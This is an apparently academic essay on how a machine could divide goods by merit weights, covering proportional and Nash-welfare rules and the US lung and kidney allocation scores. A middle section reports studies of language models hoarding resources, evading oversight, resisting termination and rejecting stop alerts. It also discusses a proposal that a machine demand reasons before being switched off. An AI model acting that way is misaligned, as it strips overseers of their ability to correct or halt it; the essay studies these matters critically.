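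For a single divisible good, the method gives the same answer as the proportional rule if utility is linear, meaning each extra kilogram does a person as much good as the last. Then uᵢ = aᵢsᵢ, where aᵢ is a constant for each person. The division that maximises the product also maximises its logarithm, which is Σᵢ mᵢ ln aᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ ln sᵢ. The first sum is the same for every division, so it makes no difference who enjoys food more. In the second sum, giving Ana a little more raises the total at a rate of her merit divided by her share, and taking it from Ben lowers the total at a rate of his merit divided by his share. If the two rates differ, the machine can raise the total by moving food to whoever has the higher rate. At the best division, merit divided by share is therefore the same for everyone, so shares are proportional to merit. In *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, Suksompong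 gives this result as the reason for putting the weights in the exponents.

In the example, with merits of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 and utility equal to kilograms, the proportional division scores highest, at 35.1. A division of 60, 25 and 15 kg scores 33.9, an equal split scores 33.3, and giving everything to Ana scores zero.

So weighted Nash welfare is worth the extra work only when utility is more complicated. If Chloe can store only 15 kg and anything more would spoil, the proportional rule still gives her 21 kg. Weighted Nash welfare gives her 15 kg and divides the other 85 kg between Ana and Ben in the ratio 47 to 32, so Ana gets about 51 kg and Ben about 34 kg. It can also handle several goods at once when people value them differently. *Tractable Fragments of the Maximum Nash Welfare Problem* (2021) mentions the allocation of water among its uses. But the machine has to know people's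 utilities, which they may misreport.

### Goods that cannot be divided

Some goods, such as a place on a course, cannot be divided into percentage shares. With a single indivisible good, the simplest rule is to rank people by merit and give the good to the person ranked first. Ana gets it under the first weighting, Chloe under the second and Ben under the third. Ranking exaggerates small differences, since a person with a merit of 0.34 gets the whole good and a person with 0.33 gets nothing. It can also leave ties. If there are two places and need has the largest weight, Chloe gets one, but ranking does not settle who gets the other because Ana and Ben both have a merit of 0.27.

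Merit can serve as the tie-breaker. A college might admit students by exam results and consider merit only when two candidates have the same result. The merit weights then have much less influence, and in simulations of kidney matching only their order mattered.

When there are several items, people can take turns to choose. Suksompong describes a rule that gives each turn to the person with the fewest picks so far relative to their merit. Suppose the 100 kg comes in ten sealed parcels. If the merits are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, and ties go to the person with the most merit, the order is Ana, Ben, Chloe, Ana, Ben, Ana, Chloe, Ben, Ana, Ana. Ana gets five parcels, Ben three and Chloe two, close to the exact shares of 4.7, 3.2 and 2.1. If the parcels differ, each person takes the best one left.

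This version favors people with little merit, because everyone gets a first pick before anyone gets a second. Suksompong gives the extreme example of ten identical items shared among nine people with a weight of 1 and one person with a weight of 100. The rule gives each person one item, while a standard that stays close to proportional shares gives the tenth person at least nine. No version can meet that standard and also give each of the other nine people an item. Other versions of the rule produce results between these two, and they correspond to the methods that countries use to turn votes into seats in parliament.

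Weighted Nash welfare is less reliable for indivisible items than for divisible goods. Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, describe three people and three items, two of them good and one poor. The third person finds the poor item slightly useful, and the other two find it worthless. If the third person gets a good item, one of the others has a utility of zero, which makes the weighted product of their utilities zero. The machine therefore gives her the poor item, even if she has by far the most merit. According to *Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (2021), adding an item can also leave somebody worse off under this method, and taking turns is the better choice in this respect.

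Babaioff and colleagues propose a guaranteed minimum instead. They treat each person's entitlement as a budget and set the minimum at the value of what that person could still afford if an opponent chose the item prices, which must add up to the total of all the budgets. With three or more people, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone this minimum. They prove that everyone can always get at least three fifths of it if a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values.

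Another option is a lottery weighted by merit, in which Ana has a 47 percent chance of winning the place on the course, Ben 32 percent and Chloe 21 percent. Each person's chance is proportional to their merit, and over many draws their winnings will be roughly proportional too. In any single draw, however, Ana is more likely to lose than to win, even though she has the most merit. That may be tolerable for a food parcel, but it would be an odd way to allocate the flute in Aristotle's example, which is meant to go to the best player.

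With several items, less is left to chance. The machine can give Ana four parcels, Ben three and Chloe two, then raffle the tenth with chances of 70, 20 and 10 percent. (These match the feature weights only by coincidence.) On average they receive exactly 4.7, 3.2 and 2.1 parcels, and each person's actual number is always less than one parcel from their average. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) shows that lotteries like this, fair before the draw and nearly fair after it, also exist when the items differ and people value them differently.

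### An equal floor

A machine can also limit how much depends on merit by giving everyone the same basic amount and dividing only the surplus by merit. With a basic amount of 20 kg each, 40 kg remains, and the first weighting gives Ana 39 kg, Ben 33 kg and Chloe 28 kg. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* that English football's Premier League divides its broadcasting revenue in a similar way, with an equal share for each club plus merit payments that reward success.

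Their own rule is for claims problems, so nobody receives more than they claim. In their example, one person claims 50 from a total of 100, and another claims 100. Strict proportionality gives them about 33 and 67. With a floor of 25 each, the remaining claims are 25 and 75, and dividing the remaining 50 in that ratio brings their totals to 37.5 and 62.5. Raising the floor to 50 produces an equal split. The designer can therefore move from proportional to equal shares by changing only the floor, but the mathematics doesn't determine how high the floor should be.

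A floor is equivalent to adding one more feature to the weighting, membership, on which everybody scores the same. In the food example, membership has a weight of 0.6, and the other weights shrink to 0.28, 0.08 and 0.04. A floor therefore limits the damage from bad weights. If the weighting that favours work is replaced by the one that favours standing, Ana loses 25 kg without a floor but only 10 kg with one. A cap on the weight of any one feature also limits the damage, but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum. Floors do give people a new incentive to register twice, because anyone who manages it collects two floors.

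### Exact weights or only an order

Designers are rarely sure of their weights to the first decimal place, so it helps to know which rules are sensitive to the exact values. Suppose the cooperative cannot decide between one weighting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a milder one (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). Ana comes first, Ben second and Chloe third under both.

| Rule | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Weights 0.5, 0.35, 0.15 | What the rule needs |
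|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule, or weighted Nash welfare with linear utility | 47, 32, 21 kg | 38.5, 32.5, 29 kg | Exact merits |
| Floor of 20 kg, surplus by merit | 38.8, 32.8, 28.4 kg | 35.4, 33, 31.6 kg | Exact merits, with less at stake |
| Weighted lottery for one item | 47, 32, 21% | 38.5, 32.5, 29% | Exact merits |
| Taking turns for ten parcels | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3 | Approximate merits |
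| Ranking for one item | Ana | Ana | Order of merits |

A ranking needs only the order of people's merits, but the order of the weights is not always enough to determine it. Ana and Ben have equal need, so Ana ranks above Ben exactly when work weighs more than twice as much as standing. With weights of 0.4 for work, 0.35 for need and 0.25 for standing, work is still the most important feature and standing the least, but Ben ranks first, with a merit of 0.365 to Ana's 0.335.

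If the members can agree only on the order of importance, they could use a strict priority rule, which compares people on the most important feature and turns to the next only to break a tie. This rule needs no numerical weights. Its drawback is that Chloe's three dependants would be ignored when she was compared with anyone who had worked an hour more.

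## How much merit the machine gives itself and its owner

A machine that divides goods may be a candidate for a share itself, and so may its owner. Berberich and Diepold reason that a machine needs no personal belongings, so it seems reasonable to set its own merit rather low and its owner's rather high. They argue that a machine inclined to rate itself low will not pursue money or power, and that it will not want to lose this inclination because virtue will be part of its nature. From this brief argument, they conclude that a virtuous AI would not be prone to the dystopias in which an AI takes over the world.

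The argument starts by inferring low merit from low need, which are different things. A surgeon who doesn't need a bonus may still have earned it. If merit is based on contribution, a machine that does most of the work has a lot of merit, however little it needs. Elsewhere in the paper, Berberich and Diepold expect the first buyers of service robots to live in luxury apartments. These owners need very little more, so by the same reasoning their merit should be low too.

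The machine's lack of need is still a fair reason to leave it out of the division. Its electricity and repairs can count as running costs, which Ana and Ben's cooperative would pay before dividing the surplus.

### Money and power as means

A merit weight governs how much the machine keeps when it divides something, but not what it might acquire along the way. Suppose a machine whose own merit is zero has to get as much food as possible to Ana, Ben and Chloe. It will keep none of the food, but money would let it buy more, and control of the warehouse would let it stop anyone from interrupting deliveries. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful, and so are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system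 told to cure cancer as fast as possible takes nothing for itself but gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials.

Thorstad thinks people overstate the danger. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting a takeover requires showing that machines will seek power to a catastrophic degree, and he argues that the leading arguments fail to show this. If he is right, Berberich and Diepold's conclusion looks safer, but their argument for it does not, because Thorstad refrains from robbery out of concern for others, not out of a low opinion of his own merit. A machine would need similar values. Berberich and Diepold do want it to respect the law and deal fairly, and those virtues would do more than modesty to keep it away from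 the warehouse.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested how often language models take actions beyond what a task requires, such as hoarding resources, evading oversight or resisting termination. The researchers put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks in total. After a correction based on human checks, the rate of such actions ranged from zero to about 5.6 percent of tasks across models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often started tasks that nobody had assigned to it, and the researchers partly attributed this to hallucination. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, which left little time for accumulated power to become useful. Nobody had given these models a low merit weight, so something else must explain their restraint.

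### Whether the disposition lasts

Berberich and Diepold expand on the last step of their argument when they discuss temperance. They argue that a very capable machine might rewrite extra layers of code meant to restrain it, but would have no reason to remove a restraint that is part of its character. This is plausible, since an agent that cares about something doesn't usually want to stop caring about it. But the argument covers only changes that the machine makes on purpose, and training can change a disposition whether or not the machine wants it changed.

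Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points during training. They gave it the same 76 tasks each time and counted the answers that contained self-preserving, deceptive or similar reasoning. The rate was 25 percent after the model learned from example answers and 38 percent after training on preferences. It peaked at 46 percent early in the reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. By the end it had fallen to 12 percent.

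The exact figures are uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the answers at the peak. The tasks also measured what the model wrote rather than what it would do, and the final change was for the better. Even so, a designer who trains a machine to be modest and then trains it to be good at something else has little reason to assume it will stay as modest.

A stable disposition can also be a problem if it is the wrong one. In their experiment, Azarm and colleagues sent some models an alert to abandon their work, along with a code from the models' original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts on the grounds that someone was trying to trick it. Some suspicion was reasonable, since the alert arrived as an ordinary user message. But a machine with bad merit weights might also reject an engineer's attempt to correct them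 as a trick.

Berberich and Diepold's modest machine would still claim at least one thing for itself. They also want a courageous machine to have a balanced instinct for self-preservation and to ask for reasons before it lets anyone switch it off permanently.

### The owner's share

Berberich and Diepold give no separate argument for the owner's high merit. Ownership is usually a basis for entitlement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, entitlement depends on laws and other social rules in a way that desert does not. If an undeserving person inherits a machine that gives its owner high merit, that person immediately gains merit without having done anything.

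An owner could reply that merit is irrelevant. As Babcock explains, Nozick argued against Rawls by moving the debate about distribution from desert to entitlement. If a machine bakes bread from its owner's flour, the owner can say that the bread is theirs and there is nothing to divide. This is a good reply about the bread, but it does not extend to goods that belong to several people. It is also a reason to keep ownership out of the merit weighting, because including it means other people's merits can weaken the owner's claim to their own property. A better program would first check what belongs to whom and then divide only the rest by merit.

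Owners can deserve something too. If Ben bought the cooperative's machine, he put in money and took a risk, and the program can count that like any other contribution. An extra weight for being the owner would count his money twice. It would also bring back the oligarch's standard, under which wealth is itself merit.

Suppose an owner, a neighbour and a machine are to share 100 units of something by the proportional rule.

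| Merits (owner, neighbour, machine) | Owner | Neighbour | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 1 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When the machine's merit drops from 1 to zero, the owner gets two thirds of the ten units the machine gives up and still ends up with twice as much as the neighbour. Changing the machine's merit doesn't alter that ratio, so a machine that gives itself little or no merit can still divide the units very unfairly. The neighbour can only get as much as the owner if somebody changes the two people's weights, as in the third and fourth rows.

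Giving the machine a "rather low" merit is also riskier than giving it zero. If the owner controls whatever the machine holds, the owner in the first row effectively has 70 units. An owner with five such machines, each with a merit of 1, would control about 79 units and leave the neighbour with 21. A fixed merit per machine therefore favours whoever registers the most claimants, as an equal floor does.

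There is a commercial case for favouring owners. Berberich and Diepold point out that a utilitarian service robot, which weighed everyone's needs equally, would probably soon leave its buyers for a crisis area where it could do more good. They prefer virtue ethics partly because it gives more attention to people close by. Few customers would pay for a robot that leaves them, so it makes sense for the owner to have first call on its working time, but this doesn't justify giving the owner a larger share of what the whole street owns together.

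### Giving the wealth to the community

Berberich and Diepold mention proposals to give the wealth that machines produce to the community, but do not name any. A recent example is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the act would require AI companies with annual sales above 200 million dollars to pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in their own stock into a public fund. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that a yearly dividend of 5 percent would pay everyone in America more than 1,000 dollars.

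Sanders argues that AI was built from humanity's accumulated knowledge and the work of tens of millions of people. This argument is about contribution, but the payments would not depend on it. A novelist whose books trained a model would get the same as a newborn baby, and a novelist in Kenya would get nothing. Equal payments make more sense if the knowledge is a common inheritance to which everyone has an equal claim. Sanders also compares it to a public resource, which fits this reading better.

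CPA Practice Advisor judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress, though the general idea has support elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would pay returns directly to citizens. In a survey covered by Stanciuc (2026), 69% of Americans surveyed supported making big AI companies hand over half their stock. The amount of money available is less certain. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to turn a profit, although Anthropic declared one for the second quarter of 2026.

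A fund of this kind would change who owns the companies but not the machines' merit weights. If the owner in the table were an AI company, the public would hold half its stock, but the machine could still give the company twice as much as the neighbour. A designer could instead give the community a weight, for example by paying the machine's ten units into a common pot. If the owner and the neighbour shared the pot equally, they would end up with 65 and 35 units. The community's weight would have to be much larger than the machine's was to make much difference.

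### Machines with claims of their own

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the machine's low merit is the harmless part of the proposal. They start from Rawls's later work, which counts someone as a full member of society if they have two capacities. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A machine without feelings could therefore be a person in the political sense and have claims of justice.

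Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask the reader to imagine machines with both capacities that have worked alongside people, followed the rules and helped to produce a surplus. The people then announce that the machines will get none of it because machines feel nothing. Yet the machines could have used a share, since Rawls measures shares in all-purpose means such as income and liberties, and a machine devoted to research could spend income on computing power. Their lack of feeling also made no difference to the work. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that people could not justify these terms to the machines and would be imposing them.

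Many readers will object that a share is wasted on something that cannot feel pain or pleasure. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that, for Rawls, the strength of a citizen's claim does not depend on how receiving the goods would feel. This reply will persuade people who already accept Rawls's approach more than those who think justice matters because of its effects on beings that can suffer. Lazar briefly defended the opposite position in earlier work.

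Designers do not have to give today's machines a share on this account. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems have the two capacities, and they expect that someone would have to build those capacities in deliberately. They also doubt that future machines should have the same rights as humans, because if a machine can copy itself at will, it is hard to say how many claimants there are. The merit weights would not apply to such a claim anyway, because Rawls does not make a citizen's fair share depend on merit.

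But the argument does expose a gap in Berberich and Diepold's reasoning. They set the machine's merit low before asking whether it could have a claim, and they want it to be content with the result, so we couldn't use its lack of complaint to judge whether the division is fair. They also say that if people can't distinguish a machine's moral behaviour from a human's, we can call the machine moral for all practical purposes. A machine that met this standard would nearly have Rawls's sense of justice, so the case for ignoring its claims weakens as their project succeeds.

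The designers could reply that their machine lacks the second capacity because it never wants to revise its own modesty. That might be true, but they would then need to defend keeping the machine from having a claim by making it unable to want one.

### Who should set these two weights

Learning seems a poor way to set the merit weight of either the owner or the machine. Berberich and Diepold want other people's reactions to help shape the machine's reward function, and the person who reacts most often to a household robot is likely to be its owner. Suppose the owner rates 90 out of 100 divisions and would like a 70–30 split, while the neighbour rates the other ten and would like 50–50. A program that learns the average of these ratings will settle on 68–32, whereas counting each person once would give 60–40. This can happen even when everyone rates honestly, and an owner who wanted to manipulate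 the program would have plenty of opportunity. Learning the machine's own merit is no safer, particularly if a language model does the judging and has learned to give self-interested answers in training.

Fixing the weights in advance stops owners from influencing them through feedback, but owners can still influence the design because they are the manufacturer's customers. A machine that quietly favours its buyer is easier to sell than one that treats the buyer and the neighbours equally. The simplest protection is to give ownership a weight of zero when dividing common goods, and to tell everyone who shares the goods about this rule. The program can still learn how much hours or money should count, as long as it doesn't use a proxy for ownership, such as which account gives it the most instructions.

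The machine's own merit can also be zero. But people should treat this as their own decision, and they may have to revisit it if someone builds a machine with Rawls's two capacities. Neither the owner nor the machine should be able to change the value alone, since both would be judging their own case.

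## Fixing the weights before the machine is used

Designers who fix merit weights in advance can have a committee choose them or take them from a survey. Organ transplantation has a well-documented example of each method. Because organs are scarce, a program in both examples compares patients using weights that people set beforehand. Most of those weights have little to do with merit, but the same methods could produce weights for awarding a scholarship or dividing a cooperative's surplus.

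### The American lung score

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs. Since March 2023, it has ranked people waiting for lungs by a single composite allocation score between 0 and 100. Before that, a program sorted patients into 36 groups by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, then ranked them within each group. The boundaries between groups produced odd results. Miller and Alcorn (2021) point out in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that a very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could not move ahead of a healthier one 249 miles away whose blood type was identical to the donor's.

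The new score is a weighted sum of a patient's ratings, which run from 0 to 100 percent on every attribute. The patient with the highest total gets the first offer. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score* gives the current weights, which differ from those of 2023.

| Attribute | Kind of reason | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant | Need | 25 | 23.61 |
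| Long expected survival after a transplant | Expected benefit | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | Need | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | Need | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | Need | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | Need and expected benefit | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | Past contribution | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance from the donor hospital | Efficiency | 10 | 15 |

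The second column is only a rough guide, but it shows that little of the score concerns merit. Only the points for living donors reward something the patient did.

The weights mean nothing without the scales that produce the ratings. For survival after a transplant, the scale is a straight line over five years, so a patient with half the maximum expected survival gets half the points. The scale for urgency is a curve:

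rating = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient with half a year gets only a sixth of the points, and a patient with ten days gets 91 percent. Miller and Alcorn justify the curve by the patient's chance of getting another offer. When a day passes, someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of their remaining chances, but someone who can wait 100 days loses only 1 percent.

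Together, the weights and scales determine how much very different things count relative to each other. Having donated an organ is worth 4.72 points, a fifth of the maximum for survival after a transplant. A patient gets as much for one extra year of expected life in the five years after surgery, or for being so short or so tall that hardly any donor's lungs would fit. The lung score therefore does something close to trading height against virtue, which Aristotle thought absurd, but it makes sense here because height affects how long a patient has to wait for suitable lungs.

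### How the committee chose the numbers

OPTN's lung committee began by finding out how much weight the old rules had implicitly given each factor. Researchers fitted a points system to past allocations and found that proximity to the donor accounted for 81 percent of the score, medical priority for 10 percent, blood type for 5 percent and age for 4 percent. Alcorn (2020) notes in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* that the 81 percent figure comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far for lungs to travel. Over more realistic distances, proximity still mattered most, but its weight was much lower.

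OPTN then ran an online exercise in which 196 people compared six attributes two at a time and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely important. The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, treats these ratings as ratios, so rating urgency 3 against efficiency means that urgency should weigh three times as much. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 percent of the participants and patients 31 percent. The exercise took eight minutes on average.

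Alcorn reports the weights with six groups of participants counting equally. Being under 18 received 22 percent, survival after a transplant 19, urgency 18, the biological factors together 18, prior living donation 11 and efficiency 10. The groups disagreed considerably. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked prior donors first, whereas every other group ranked them last or second to last. Only the hospital professionals ranked urgency first.

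The committee had ten weightings simulated on a computer before choosing one. The weighting it chose produced 260 deaths on the waiting list, compared with 435 under the old rules. Another, which gave urgency twice as much weight as survival after a transplant, produced 231. The committee preferred to weight the two equally because this gave the best combined survival before and after transplants, and because most participants wanted it. Other simulations helped to set upper limits. Raising the weight for under-18s above 20 percent brought them little further benefit, and a weight above 10 percent on blood type risked leaving patients with easily matched types worse off than the rest.

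### Points for having given an organ

Participants wanted to give prior donors 11 or 12 percent of the weight, but the committee gave prior donors 5 percent. It reasoned that a larger weight would leave less for something else, that prior donors very rarely need lungs, and that any damage to their health would already raise their urgency score.

The appeal to rarity is weak. If a rare feature gains weight and all the others shrink in proportion, patients without the feature keep the same order among themselves. A 12 percent weight for prior donation would have changed a ranking only when a prior donor was on the list, and the participants presumably wanted it to affect those cases.

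The committee said more about why donors should get any points. Miller and Alcorn mention the principle of making people whole and the duty of doctors to protect their patients. Both sound more like compensation for a sacrifice than a prize for good conduct. Transplant professionals also told the committee that the priority helps when they talk to people who are thinking of donating. This makes the priority an incentive, which can be worthwhile even if nobody deserves it.

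US law limited what the committee could reward, because it bans giving anything of value in exchange for an organ and requires allocation to follow medical criteria. The committee argued that living donation counts as a medical criterion because every donor has had an operation. By the same reasoning, patients get no points for funding transplant research or signing up to donate after death. The law, rather than the designers' theory of merit, may also determine which good deeds count in other merit weightings.

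### Two revisions

Soon after the new score started, the transplant rate fell among patients with blood type O. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha explains that the old rules had favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's, and that the simulations underestimated the effect of dropping this preference. Patients of every blood type can accept type O lungs, but type O patients can accept no others, so they faced more competition without the preference.

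OPTN corrected this in September 2023 by giving type O patients the full 5 points for blood type. It changed only the scale and kept the weight on blood type at 5 percent. The choice of scale can make a large difference. On the curve that OPTN still uses for height, a patient who is incompatible with half of all donors, about the share for type O patients, gets only 9 percent of the available points.

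The next revision was more contentious. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that more lungs were going to patients out of list order and connected the rise with the 2023 score. One proposal was to put more weight on distance, so that fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list. According to the lung committee's minutes from OPTN (2025), twelve members voted to leave the score alone for the time being. Out-of-sequence allocation was already falling, and the simulations suggested slightly lower transplant rates for children and short patients under the change. As a fallback, nine members chose a 15 percent weight on distance and three abstained.

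Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to adopt the fallback as an emergency measure. According to its minutes (OPTN, 2025), the board acknowledged the improvement but also discussed whether it would last once people were no longer being observed.

The other weights all shrank by the same proportion, to 85/90 of what they had been, so urgency still weighs the same as survival after a transplant. The board also replaced the distance scale, which affected scores more than the increase from 10 to 15 percent did. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the old and new formulas. Under the old formula, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than a patient 400 miles away. Under the new formula, the gap is 9 points, nearly twice what a patient gets for having donated an organ.

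### A survey of the public

Kidney exchanges use weights too. A patient with a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and a program searches for the best set of swaps. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the opaque and ad hoc way committees often set the weights, and tries to derive them from the judgments of ordinary people instead.

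Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependants was next with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the top three. Contribution to society, the closest attribute on the list to civic merit, got seven. The format may have influenced these counts. The instructions used age as an example, and someone who would have agreed that criminal records matter may not have thought of them.

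Freedman and colleagues then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. This makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants chose which patient in every pair should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

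To turn the choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each option one score. It treats every comparison as a contest. If the scores of patients i and j are pᵢ and pⱼ, the probability that a participant prefers i is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

In their example, 100 people judge each pair of three patients, a, b and c. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set at 1.00. If 63 people prefer a to b, 72 prefer a to c, and 58 prefer b to c, the best fit gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40.

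These scores predict 64, 71 and 59 percent, which are close to the real figures, but two adjustable scores cannot reproduce three percentages exactly. In the model, the odds of a beating c must equal the odds of a beating b multiplied by the odds of b beating c. Given the observed choices between a and b and between b and c, a should therefore beat c about 70 percent of the time. The real figure was 72 percent, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the three percentages.

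The eight kidney patients came out as follows.

| Patient | How often participants chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
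| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each attribute has its own effect, which is closer to a merit weighting. The published table appears to print these results against the wrong patients. As printed, heavy drinking would matter less than cancer, the reverse of what participants chose. The printed numbers also break the model's rule that the score of a young heavy drinker, multiplied by the score of a young patient with cancer, should equal the score of a young patient with both. If the column is instead in the order of the patients' identification numbers, both problems disappear. Being 70 then multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and cancer by 0.29, and the ranking is the same as in the table above.

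On that reading, age has the most influence, although nobody is responsible for being 70. Drinking comes second and is the only one of the three that could plausibly be a desert base.

### What the scores measure

The scores in the table depend on how many people preferred one patient to another, not on how strongly they felt. They therefore don't show that the first patient's life is worth more than 300 times the last one's, and Freedman and colleagues warn against this sort of reading. If every participant had chosen the first patient every time, that patient's best-fitting score would have been infinitely larger than the others, even if they had all found the choice difficult. The lung exercise avoided this problem by asking how much more important one attribute was, though one person may answer 5 where another with the same view would answer 7.

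This matters for goods that can be divided. If a machine put these eight scores into the proportional rule, the first patient would get 67 percent of the good and the last about 0.2 percent. Nobody in the survey asked for such a division, since participants were choosing who should get one kidney. A designer who wants to divide a good has to ask people how much each patient should get.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores more cautiously. Their program first finds the largest number of patients that swaps can help. It uses the scores only when several solutions help that many, and then picks the one with the highest total. The researchers had never asked whether two favoured patients should come before three others, so they did not let the weights decide such cases.

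They tested the program in simulations of an exchange over five years, with 20 runs for each version. About 62 percent of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores to break ties. But with the scores, the first patient in the table was matched nearly twice as often as the last. The scores mostly affected pairs that were already hard to match, such as those in which the patient had blood type O.

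The results hardly changed when Freedman and colleagues replaced the exact scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. They could have changed more, because keeping the order does not always keep the same choice. Suppose the program must choose between helping the first and last patients in the table and helping the second and third. The first and last have the higher total under the original scores, 1.003 against 0.339, but the second and third have the higher total under the evenly spaced ones, 1.997 against 1.993. Such cases evidently made little difference overall. The finding is reassuring for designers who want to break ties, but it does not carry over to the proportional rule, which needs exact scores.

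Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their numbers in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, testing only two ages is not enough, and people should hear from experts about matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They achieved their aim of showing that the whole process could work.

### What fixed weights have going for them

Fixed weights can be published, so people can argue about them. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, objected to the 2025 change on OPTN's comment page. They argued that older patients with scarred lungs already lose points for expected survival after a transplant, and that the new weight on distance could also reduce their offers from far away. They could argue this because they knew what the score contained. In the same way,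 Ana can object to a weight of 0.7 on hours before the cooperative pays anybody.

Publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a justification for them. OPTN's committee gave reasons for most of its numbers, but a heavy drinker who asks why his score is 0.103 can learn only that it came from the choices of 289 strangers.

Designers can also test fixed weights before anyone depends on them. The lung simulations predicted far fewer deaths on the waiting list, and early evidence is consistent with that. ConsultantLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* covers a 2025 conference study that found significantly better outcomes for people on the list, especially the sickest. The drop in transplants for type O patients shows the risk of relying on simulations alone, but the mistake could at least be traced and corrected.

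Fixed weights also give two patients with the same record the same points in March and in October, as long as nobody revises the weights in between. The program cannot start favouring whoever complained most recently. But whatever the weights, the list is fair only if staff follow it. A federal representative told the lung committee that about 15 percent of lungs in 2024 were allocated out of sequence.

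### Whose views, and which cases

Fixed weights reflect the views of whoever supplied them. In its final round of comparisons, the lung committee gave 31 percent of the weight to under-18s and 6 percent to efficiency, while the wider community gave them 22 and 10 percent (OPTN, 2021). Neither answer is obviously mistaken, so choosing whom to ask partly determines the weights. Learning during use doesn't remove this problem, since a program still has to learn from somebody, but it is usually easier to find out who supplied fixed weights.

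Fixed weights also handle unforeseen cases badly. Suppose a pipe bursts at the cooperative and Ben spends a night saving the stock. If the program records only hours and money, it will treat the night like any other shift. OPTN deals with unusual patients through a review board of twelve, nine of whom vote on each request. They can grant extra points for urgency, expected survival, biology or access, up to the maximum for each category, but none for distance. A small cooperative could let any member ask for a similar review. Reviews would make decisions somewhat less consistent and would probably favour people who argue their case well, but without them the cooperative would have to apply the formula even when everyone can see that it has missed something.

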